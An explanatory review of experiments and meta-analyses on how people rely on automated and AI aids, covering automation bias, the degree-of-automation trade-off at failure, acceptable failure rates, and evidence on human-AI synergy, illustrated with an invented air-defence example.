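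A larger difficulty is that changing an answer measures reliance, which may or may not be justified. Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies. In their experiment, the recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect, so whatever the instructions said about testing, it was right only about half the time, no better than a coin toss between the two possible answers. Someone who knew this would have ignored every recommendation, but participants had only the description of the adviser. They could reasonably give more weight to one described as extensively tested, and the switching rates don't show how much weight would have been too much.

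The participants themselves did hardly better than chance. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, even though these rounds had no time limit or hidden features. Many people therefore had little reason to stick to their first answer. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The adviser would have disagreed with them in about half the rounds, so if they switched only when it disagreed, they switched in nearly half of all disagreements, which is close to the coin-flip rule.

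The experiment usefully compares human and AI advisers, because if people follow wrong advice from both equally often, they may just be willing to take advice in general. Participants switched their answers most often for the human analyst when the advisers were well tested, but more often for the AI when the advisers were still in training. This does not look like a simple preference for machines. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people regard even an unfinished algorithm as safer than an untrained analyst.

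### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel on such a task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compared them with 702 participants from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

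The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, but its main comparison gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5 and 4.6 percent), while the civilians made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group.

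Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust in AI, and suggest that military education contributed, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill at identifying aircraft is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians 52 percent. A person who is good at the task should change fewer answers on the advice of an adviser that is right half the time, even if they know nothing about AI. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing record is better evidence of calibration, because thorough testing would normally mean fewer errors in service. In the experiment, however, tested and untested advisers were equally unreliable.

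The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. Of the cadets, 72 percent were male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. The cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background index, and the civilians scored 0.25. Any of these differences could affect how people take advice. A fairer test of training would compare cadets before and after a course, or randomly assign some of them to take it first.

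To separate misuse from disuse, Kahn and colleagues also examined the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against visible features. They counted switching to a wrong answer as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The civilians followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. That total is close to the number of easier rounds in which civilians received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds with correct advice. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice would roughly double the rate, so misuse rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

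Similar average scores on a trust questionnaire can hide differences in behaviour and attitudes. Cadets and civilians behaved differently but had almost the same average score on the trust scale, 0.61 and 0.59. Their answers to individual questions also differed. Among civilians, the share who thought AI more accurate than people was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while among cadets it was 7 points smaller.

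### Attempts to improve reliance

Displaying an aid's confidence in each answer could help operators decide which answers to accept and which to check, but experiments have not consistently found a benefit. In two of their three dot experiments, Bartlett and McCarley gave participants an estimate of the strength of the aid's evidence along with its answer. Performance was similar in the third, where participants saw only the answer. They later tested other ways of displaying the advice and found no effect on how much participants depended on the aid (*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*). Some older experiments found that people did better with graded warnings, such as alarms with four levels of urgency, but others found no benefit.

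Confidence ratings can still be useful. They helped in the work of Steyvers and colleagues, where a statistical model combined the human and machine judgments, whereas people in the dot experiments had to weigh confidence in their heads. If that mental weighing is the problem, the designer could ask the operator for a confidence rating and have a program combine it with the software's. The operator would then lose the final say on the label, which may be acceptable for identifying an aircraft but not for deciding to fire.

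Telling people about the aid's general reliability is easier, and the Canadian work and the cadets' results suggest that it changes behaviour. It can improve decisions only if the stated reliability is accurate for the cases at hand. A figure from tests in clear weather may lead people to rely on the aid too much in a sandstorm, and a single overall figure hides any difference in reliability between "enemy" and "civilian" labels.

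Explanations might help people recognise when an aid is wrong, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite a 2025 paper by Romeo and Conti, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The more effective designs encourage users to check the output against something else. In the air-defence battery, a display that reads "hostile because of speed and heading" gives the operator a reason to agree with the label. If it also showed the nearest civil corridor and the last radio call, the operator could check whether the label is wrong.

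Training could expose people to the aid's errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An instructor could insert faults into simulator sessions to keep operators alert without making the fielded aid worse. The sessions would also have to include plenty of correct advice, because operators who see mostly errors may learn to reject good labels, and with a very accurate aid, disuse can do more harm than misuse.

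Another common proposal is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the software's advice. This makes the operator look at the evidence first, and it lets researchers count good and bad changes of mind. Both aircraft experiments used this order for everyone, so they cannot show whether it reduces misuse. It might increase disuse if people become attached to their first answer, as clinicians seem to have done in four of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Answering first is therefore most attractive when the operator is about as accurate as the software. If the software is much more accurate, answering first could lower the team's score. It also takes time, which an operator facing a missile may not have.

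### What short experiments leave out

Participants in these studies risk very little. In the dot experiments they were paid the same however well they did, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to earn bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course total. Someone who would be held responsible for shooting down an airliner has more reason to check a label, but may also be under enough stress to check less. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect is stronger, and accident investigators can look for automation bias in real engagements only after something has gone wrong.

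Errors are also much more frequent in the laboratory. A 93 percent reliable aid is wrong about once in 14 cases, so participants soon learn that it can fail. If the battery's software mislabelled one aircraft in 10,000, a crew that saw 40 aircraft a day would wait 250 days, on average, for the first error. Experiments with frequent errors probably understate how readily such a crew would accept a wrong label.

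Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure after a long run of correct advice, which is closer to what happens on the job. They distinguished wrong advice, which can trigger automation bias, from missing advice, which reveals that people have stopped monitoring for themselves (complacency). Each participant can experience a first failure only once, so measuring the effect precisely requires many more people. The run of correct advice in an experiment is also far shorter than months of duty.

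Bartlett and McCarley's best rule, the optimum in this comparison, assumes that the person and the aid make independent errors. If their errors are correlated, the best possible score is usually lower, and some of the apparent waste is unavoidable.

Finally, most participants had only one task. An operator who also has to answer the radio and watch for missiles may follow the software's labels with little checking because the time is better spent on those other tasks. If the experimenter scores only the labels, this looks like misuse whenever the software is wrong. The experimenter has to score the other tasks too to find out whether it was a sensible choice.

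## Experiments on how much to automate and what happens at failure

An aid that suggests a label leaves the rest of the engagement to the operator. The degree of automation rises if the software also recommends which aircraft to engage, and rises further if it fires after a countdown. Many researchers expect that the more of the task the machine does, the better the team performs while the automation works and the worse it performs when the automation fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect and sums it up in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021) as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls".

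The supposed cause is the out-of-the-loop problem: operators who no longer choose the actions lose track of the situation.

### A typical experiment

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system ran by itself until a fault occurred, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause, send the right repair order and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

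After a long training session and a test, the researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The second had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and the third had an aid that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid did all this and carried out the actions once the student approved. The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, with six matched faults in each:

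1. In the first block, everyone worked by hand, which gave a baseline.
2. In the next three blocks, the three aided groups had their aids, which diagnosed all of these faults correctly.
3. At the end of the fourth block, there was a seventh fault, and the aids gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers had warned the students that the aids were not perfect, but this was the first error.
4. In the fifth block, everyone worked by hand again.

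Readings appeared on the screen only when a student clicked on them, so the computer's log recorded which ones each student checked before accepting a diagnosis. The students also rated their workload after each block. Other experimenters measure situation awareness more directly, by freezing the simulator, blanking the screens and asking participants what is going on.

While the aids worked, the aided students diagnosed nearly all faults correctly, compared with 91 percent in the unaided group. When the aids were wrong, 13 of the 14 unaided students still found the true fault, but 18 of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis. The three aids compare as follows:

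| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of actions | Diagnosis, list and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to the right repair order | 28.3 | 28.5 | 20.9 |
| Seconds with oxygen out of range | 143 | 138 | 103 |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Control of oxygen by hand in the last block, compared with the first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

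The most powerful aid was the fastest, and its users reported the largest drop in workload. It did not mislead more people than the other two, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. A drawback specific to this aid appeared only in the last block, when its users controlled the oxygen slightly less well than at the start, while students using the other aids had improved. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and they found no significant fall in correct diagnoses in that block.

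The log also shows that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These 11 spent no longer than usual on each reading, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Requiring operators in the air-defence battery to open the flight plan and the radio log before approving a shot would therefore not ensure that they notice a contradiction.

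An older experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) supports the trade-off more clearly. Participants worked at one of five levels, from manual control to full automation, before the automation failed. The chart reproduced in MITRE's *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation* shows the percentage of correct answers at each level, which was lowest under full automation.

### Pooling 18 experiments

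Linda Onnasch led a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended its conclusions in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Few of the papers on the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by each outcome. They treated two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the outcome rises with every step in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and about 0 if there is no consistent direction.

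| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the hypothesis, but only the first is strong. Five of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

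Ranks also don't show how large an effect is. The capsule experiment has a τ of −0.82 for performance after a breakdown, which is close to the minimum, although its authors considered the effect weak. Because the meta-analysis ranked manual work as the lowest degree of automation, a difference between having an aid and having none can look like an effect of the degree of automation. The capsule experiment has a τ of −0.71 for situation awareness, which is the value τ takes when three aids tie and all do worse than no aid. This is evidence that having an aid reduces situation awareness, but not that a more powerful aid reduces it further.

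Onnasch and colleagues placed a critical boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. In the battery, this is the step from labelling aircraft to recommending which ones to engage. In the six experiments whose conditions crossed this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing an action helps people understand the situation, so they understand it less well when software chooses for them.

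The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments, including the capsule experiment, measured manual performance after a breakdown. In the capsule experiment, students did equally well after losing an aid that only diagnosed faults and after losing one that also recommended actions. Performance fell only among students whose aid had carried out the actions, which would put the boundary one stage later.

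Experiments with wrong advice give better support for the original boundary. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the aids were right, but when the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended a response. In a 2007 study of command decisions, Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended one specific decision.

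*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a related experiment in which the computer located and identified the target, and either the pilot or the computer controlled weapon release. Pilots who controlled the release responded faster on a separate monitoring measure, which suggests that deciding whether to fire helped keep them alert. But faster responses don't show that pilots would refuse to fire at a target the computer had misidentified.

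Requiring people to approve an automated action does not always keep them more alert than letting them veto it. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. After the aid broke down completely, people who had used the veto version did better, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The cause is uncertain because the veto version also set a fixed time limit and participants improved a lot with practice. Still, a designer who chooses approval over a veto for a missile battery should not assume that the operator will check more carefully.

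### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Students with a few hours' training may not react like professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Only one of these four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none of them found a loss.

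Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the control room and the plant's behaviour. Licensed crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand and with three degrees of computer support. At some point a valve failed to close. The degree of automation had no measurable effect on how well the crews dealt with failures or on their workload, and their situation awareness improved as automation increased.

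*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides for an earlier talk, includes the statistics. The improvement in situation awareness was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. In a different experiment, automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track of it. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts reviewed them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent. That experiment did not compare high automation with low, so it cannot show how the operators would have done with less.

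Before the nuclear results appeared in print, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued with David Kaber about whether levels of automation were worth keeping. Kaber admitted that the experiments conflicted, but thought the levels were useful to designers and that nobody had a better substitute. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber still wants more detailed accounts of how people respond at each level. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model cannot be useful if it predicts badly, and that waiting for a substitute discourages people from looking for one.

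Wickens and colleagues criticised the nuclear experiment itself. Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the procedure software kept working, and working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. In an equivalent air-defence test, the operator would face an unusual attack while the software still labelled every aircraft correctly. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software mislabels an aircraft or stops working.

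Wickens and colleagues also object that the situation-awareness questionnaire asked operators which readings were important but not what those readings showed. An operator may know that a valve matters but not know whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a loss. Wickens and colleagues also think the operators' own reports of difficulty deserved more weight.

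Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They have since argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly, because automation in use often fails when a faulty sensor gives it bad data. This is a good reason to test more kinds of failure, but the valve experiment still did not test failed software.

The choice of failure is the most convincing explanation for the difference in performance, and the questionnaire could explain the difference in situation awareness. Experience may matter too. In laboratory tasks such as submarine tracking, the software usually fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Working operators may learn that it is unreliable in certain weather or with certain equipment, and check it more carefully in those conditions.

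To separate these explanations, researchers could give students and licensed crews the same procedures and have the software skip a step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly tested control-room tasks first on novices and then on formerly licensed operators. There is also some evidence that the laboratory findings extend to experts. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues tested expert operators in a complex simulation at three realistic levels of automation, and report that the results confirm some findings from simpler laboratory tasks.

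### Skills that fade over years

An experiment that lasts a few hours cannot measure a loss of skill that develops over years. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow reported in 2006 that pilots who used automation had weaker manual flying skills and checked their instruments less effectively, according to MITRE.

Kaber expects a similar problem in partly automated cars. Adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping systems make the small, frequent corrections, while the driver remains responsible for taking over immediately in a complex emergency. The driver therefore gets less practice at handling the car. If drivers lose the ability to deal with moderately difficult hazards before engineers can automate the response, there will be a period when neither the driver nor the car handles those hazards well. Kaber does not measure how quickly either change happens, so his argument cannot establish whether a particular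 car has become more dangerous. It is still a reason not to judge a driver-assistance system only by how new users perform.

### Moving tasks back and forth

Adaptive allocation, also called dynamic allocation, could keep operators in practice on quiet days without overloading them on busy ones. The trigger for moving a task between operator and machine can be an event such as the start of a raid, a measure of the operator's workload or performance, or a request from the operator.

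The capsule experiment measured the effects of two such moves, though on a fixed schedule. When three groups of students got aids in the second block, those with the most powerful aid immediately got better at remembering to record the carbon dioxide level, while the others improved more slowly. When the aids were removed in the last block, workload rose for all three groups, and most for the group that had lost the most powerful aid. The students had a short break before taking over again, which an operator who gets a task back in the middle of a raid would not have.

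Five US Army officers studied handovers of this kind for future military helicopters. *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021) used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the automation so that researchers can observe how people behave during a handover before anyone has built the software.

A report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning, found that several airlines had started with fixed levels of cockpit automation but later let pilots choose whichever combination of autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions suited the situation. They changed because the functions could not be ranked in a simple order from less to more automation. The airlines evidently found this more workable, but the report does not compare error rates before and after the change.

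Letting the operator decide when to ask for help may work in cruise flight but not in a raid, when an overloaded operator may have no time to ask. An automatic trigger avoids that problem but can create confusion about who is doing the task. If the battery's software takes over labelling whenever there are more than 20 aircraft on the screen, and the number hovers around 20, the task will keep switching between operator and software, and the operator will have to work out each time who is doing it. The designer could reduce this by having the software take over at 25 aircraft and return the task only when there are fewer than 10, with a warning before each change.

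Adaptive allocation also makes the team harder to test. If a battery has two arrangements, testers need to score it under each one, and separately for the minutes after a change, when the operator may not yet know what the software has done.

### How rare failures have to be

Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Let p be the share of cases in which the automation is wrong, G the gain in correct answers when it is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. The automation raises the overall score if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means that

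p < G / (G + L)

In the capsule experiment, when the aids were right, they raised correct diagnoses from 91 to about 100 percent, so the gain G is 9 points. When the aids were wrong, 57 percent of aided students avoided the error, while 93 percent of unaided students found the fault, so the loss L is 36 points. If all errors are equally serious, the aids help as long as they are wrong in fewer than G/(G + L) = 9/45, or 20 percent, of cases.

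Errors often do not cost the same. In the battery, a mistake during normal operation may mean a slow response, while following a wrong recommendation may mean shooting down an airliner. If an error at failure costs k times as much as a routine error, the limit becomes

p < G / (G + kL)

The same formula applies to a further step in automation. In an invented example, the battery's software already labels aircraft, and engineers want it to recommend which ones to engage as well. Right recommendations raise the share of correct decisions from 95 to 97 percent, so G is 2 points, and wrong ones lower it from 80 to 50 percent, so L is 30 points.

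| Cost of an error at failure, compared with a routine error | Highest acceptable failure rate, capsule aids | Highest acceptable failure rate, engagement recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 5 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 times | 1 in 41 | 1 in 151 |
| 100 times | 1 in 401 | 1 in 1,501 |

The limits in the second column are stricter because the labelling software already provides most of the easy gains. It is also hard to show that a system meets such a limit. To be 95 percent confident that the recommendations are wrong less than once in 1,501 cases, testers would need about 4,500 independent cases with no failures.

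The capsule figures are rough, because each student faced only one wrong diagnosis and the unaided group had only 14 members. If the true loss were 20 points, the limit for equal costs would be 31 percent, and at 50 points it would be 15 percent. G and L also depend on p. Students whose aid was wrong in one case out of five would soon check it more carefully, so they would lose less at each failure but also gain less speed. An operator whose software has been right for years may check it less than the students did, and would then lose more than 36 points.

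The formula also treats each case as independent, but failures can happen together. If enemy aircraft start flying like airliners, software that was wrong once in 2,000 cases during testing may mislabel every attacker in a raid.

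## Meta-analyses of people working with AI

The capsule experiment tested 56 students on one task. To find out whether people and machines generally do better together, researchers have to pool many experiments. These measure success in different ways, such as correct diagnoses, minutes saved or essay quality, so a meta-analysis first converts the results to a common scale.

### What an effect size measures

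The largest meta-analyses of people working with AI report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Hedges' g includes a small correction because the difference would otherwise be overestimated in experiments with few participants.

Suppose operators alone label 80 of 100 aircraft correctly on average, operators with software label 86, and the standard deviation is 10. Then g is 6/10 = 0.6, and the average assisted operator does better than about 73 percent of the unassisted ones. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But g also depends on how much operators' scores vary. If the standard deviation were 3, the same six-aircraft difference would give a g of 2.

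A pooled average can hide differences between experiments. If teams gain 0.5 in ten experiments and lose 0.5 in ten others, the average is zero, even though the partnership made a difference in every experiment. Meta-analysts therefore also report I², the share of the variation between results that is not due to sampling error. When I² is high, the average is a poor predictor of how any particular team will do.

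### The first large synthesis

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. From 5,126 papers they kept 74 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, which gave them 106 experiments and 370 effects. Because one experiment can supply many effects, they grouped the effects by experiment in their statistical model to avoid treating results from the same participants as independent.

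People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. Compared with whichever partner was better alone, the combination did worse, with a g of −0.23. The average result was therefore augmentation without synergy. I² for the second comparison was 97.7 percent, and the average does hide opposite results:

| Experiments | Effect compared with the better partner | 95 percent confidence interval |
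|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Results differ most between experiments where the person was stronger than the AI and those where the AI was stronger. An average of −0.23 is roughly what you would get if the person was stronger in 31 percent of the evidence, and at 54 percent the average would be zero. Whether the overall result is positive or negative therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. It will tend to become more negative as AI improves, even if people use it just as well as before.

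About 85 percent of the effects came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as when labelling an aircraft. About 10 percent came from creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 effects, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation involves a lot of routine filling-in that the AI can take over, while in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person then picks the final answer.

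Showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answers are popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference to synergy. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Average synergy in those experiments was positive, at 0.22, but this was based on only four effects, and the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

Comparing the team with whichever partner scored higher makes synergy slightly harder to find, because when two partners are about equally good, one will usually score a little higher by luck. This cannot explain the loss of 0.54, because a gap in ability that large is not due to luck.

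### Hotel reviews and birds

One of the experiments in the synthesis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. Two of them had opposite results:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the team was 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. With the birds, the team was much more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone repeats this explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* and calls the lack of synergy on average their most surprising finding.

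A simpler explanation is that people who can barely spot a fake review can add almost nothing to the AI's accuracy. If half the reviews were fake and the partners' errors were independent, the d′ formula puts the best possible combination at about 73.4 percent, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone. Even perfect judgement about how much weight to give each partner would hardly have helped. Researchers could separate the explanations by testing people who are weaker than the AI overall but clearly stronger on some kinds of case. If those people still fail to achieve synergy, the problem is their judgement of when to trust the AI.

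### Errors that an average leaves out

A referee of an earlier version of the 2024 paper raised a different objection, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. The referee expected one partner to outperform the other on average in most tasks, and argued that organisations keep people involved because of rare, serious errors, to which an average score gives no extra weight.

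The invented air-defence scores show how much this can matter. The software alone makes 10 errors in 100 labels, and the team makes 14. Suppose one of the software's errors is labelling an airliner hostile, and the operator catches it. If that error is given 100 times the weight of any other, the software's weighted error total is 109 and the team's is 14.

Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and recommended measures that weight errors by their cost. But the argument for keeping the operator holds only if operators catch the costly errors, and many students in the capsule experiment followed their aid's one wrong diagnosis. An organisation that keeps a person for this reason should plant rare, serious errors in its tests and count how many the person finds.

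### The automated update of October 2026

The 2024 synthesis covers experiments published before July 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of those experiments used fairly simple classifiers, so the results may not apply to current systems. They also cite a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with the large language model GPT-4. Physicians scored a median of 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

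Vaccaro and colleagues' *AutoAnalysis* updated the synthesis for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents that can repeat the work as new papers appear. The agents started with 1,759 records and followed citations in both directions until they had 15,495. They then screened the abstracts, read 2,403 papers and kept 420, which supplied the 1,955 effects.

The pattern was the same as before, although the two sets of studies hardly overlap. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

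The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 effects include a score for the AI alone. These come from 54 experiments, while the first figure draws on 451. The two averages therefore describe different sets of experiments, and the 54 may not be typical. For example, researchers may leave out the AI's score when the AI cannot do the task by itself, in which case the 54 would over-represent tasks where AI is strong. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the second figure to −0.20, which is still a significant loss. The estimate of 0.53 may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that can arise when researchers do not publish disappointing results.

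In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues thought generative AI was a promising way to achieve synergy because it is suited to creation tasks. The update gives little support for this view so far. People and AI each performed about equally well alone on creation tasks, which should favour combining them, but the overall effect across tasks was still negative.

Results were more encouraging when the person and AI handled different parts of the task. These experiments showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) than the rest. In air defence, for example, the software would track aircraft and check them against the corridors while the operator questioned pilots by radio, instead of both labelling every aircraft. The 2024 average for separate subtasks also suggested a benefit from dividing the work. The evidence is still weak. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting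 for the number of tests. With 12 independent features that had no effect, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one reached p = 0.05. Researchers may also divide the work mainly when each partner is obviously better at one part, so the choice of task could explain the gain.

They state several other limits:

- They included only peer-reviewed experiments in English.
- The scale treats gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality as equivalent, which they may not be in practice.
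- The results do not cover long-term effects such as learning or loss of skill.
- The agents may have missed studies or misread them. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step themselves and call this a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the decisions after full reading. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but different models can make similar mistakes.

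### Whether participants could learn when to trust the AI

The typical participant in the 2024 synthesis worked with an unfamiliar AI, judged about 30 cases in a single session and never learned which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these conditions make the pooled result too pessimistic, because knowing when to trust a partner is a skill that most experiments gave people no way to learn.

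In an analysis first released in December 2025, Berger and colleagues went back to all 74 studies and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after deciding. Only 10 studies gave it, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effects. They then estimated synergy with and without feedback. According to their model, the ranges in brackets contain the true value with 95 percent probability.

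| Experiments | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Feedback appears to matter most when the AI explains its answers. People can check an explanation, such as which features of an image the AI used, and feedback shows them which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This could be why the 2024 synthesis found no overall benefit from explanations, since it combined 24 effects from experiments with feedback and 148 from experiments without it.

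In the reanalysis, the evidence that feedback produces synergy is weaker than the evidence that it is associated with smaller losses, because both ranges in the feedback column include zero. The 24 effects with both feedback and explanations come from only four studies, which may differ from the others in many ways. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to measure its effect. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that do this.

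They also looked at three data sets that recorded every trial. Participants came to follow a better AI more closely over time only when they had informative signals to learn from. Most experiments report only an average over all trials, which mixes early mistakes with later, better decisions, so the benefit of learning could be larger than the table shows.

The objection is a convincing criticism of the experiments, but how far it applies to working teams depends on the feedback they get. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while an air-defence operator may never learn what most of the aircraft on the screen were. The laboratory condition without feedback may therefore be the realistic one for air-defence crews, unless instructors give them the right answers in a simulator.

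### Synergy in ordering stock

A business that orders stock gets some feedback, because it sees what sold. According to MIT Sloan's article, AI alone has done better at forecasting demand than people or the two combined. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that people and AI together did better than either alone at the closely related task of deciding how much to order.

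Their 69 participants played a game in a classroom. In each period, they ordered units of a product such as a blazer, earned a profit on every unit sold and paid to store the rest. Deliveries took time, and some never arrived. A standard formula from operations research suggested an order based on past demand. In some games, a language model also received the formula's suggestion and generated its own, with an explanation. Each participant was to play three games, each with a different product and arrangement, in random order. Together they completed 187 games. The researchers also ran the formula and the model without people on the same products.

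| Who places the order | Average profit (standardised) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's suggestion | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the formula's suggestion | 0.482 |
| Language model, with written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who sees both suggestions and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

The better of the person and the model for each product averaged 0.484. The full team reached 0.534, a statistically significant gain of 10.2 percent (p = 0.0001).

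An average gain like this can arise without anyone benefiting from teamwork. Suppose half the participants score 0.4 alone, the other half score 0.6, and the model scores 0.5. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average rises to 0.55, above the 0.5 that the model and the average participant each score alone. But no participant beats both their own solo score and the model's.

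To test for this, Baek and colleagues compared two distributions of scores. The first is what people would get by always having the better of their own score and the model's, and the second is what they got with the model's help. If 70 percent of scores in the first distribution are 0.5 or less but only 30 percent in the second are, at least 40 percent of people must have gained from the collaboration. The largest such gap gives a minimum for the share who benefited. This minimum was 60, 30 and 36 percent for the three products. The average gain per person, by this stricter measure, was clearly positive for only one product and slightly negative for another.

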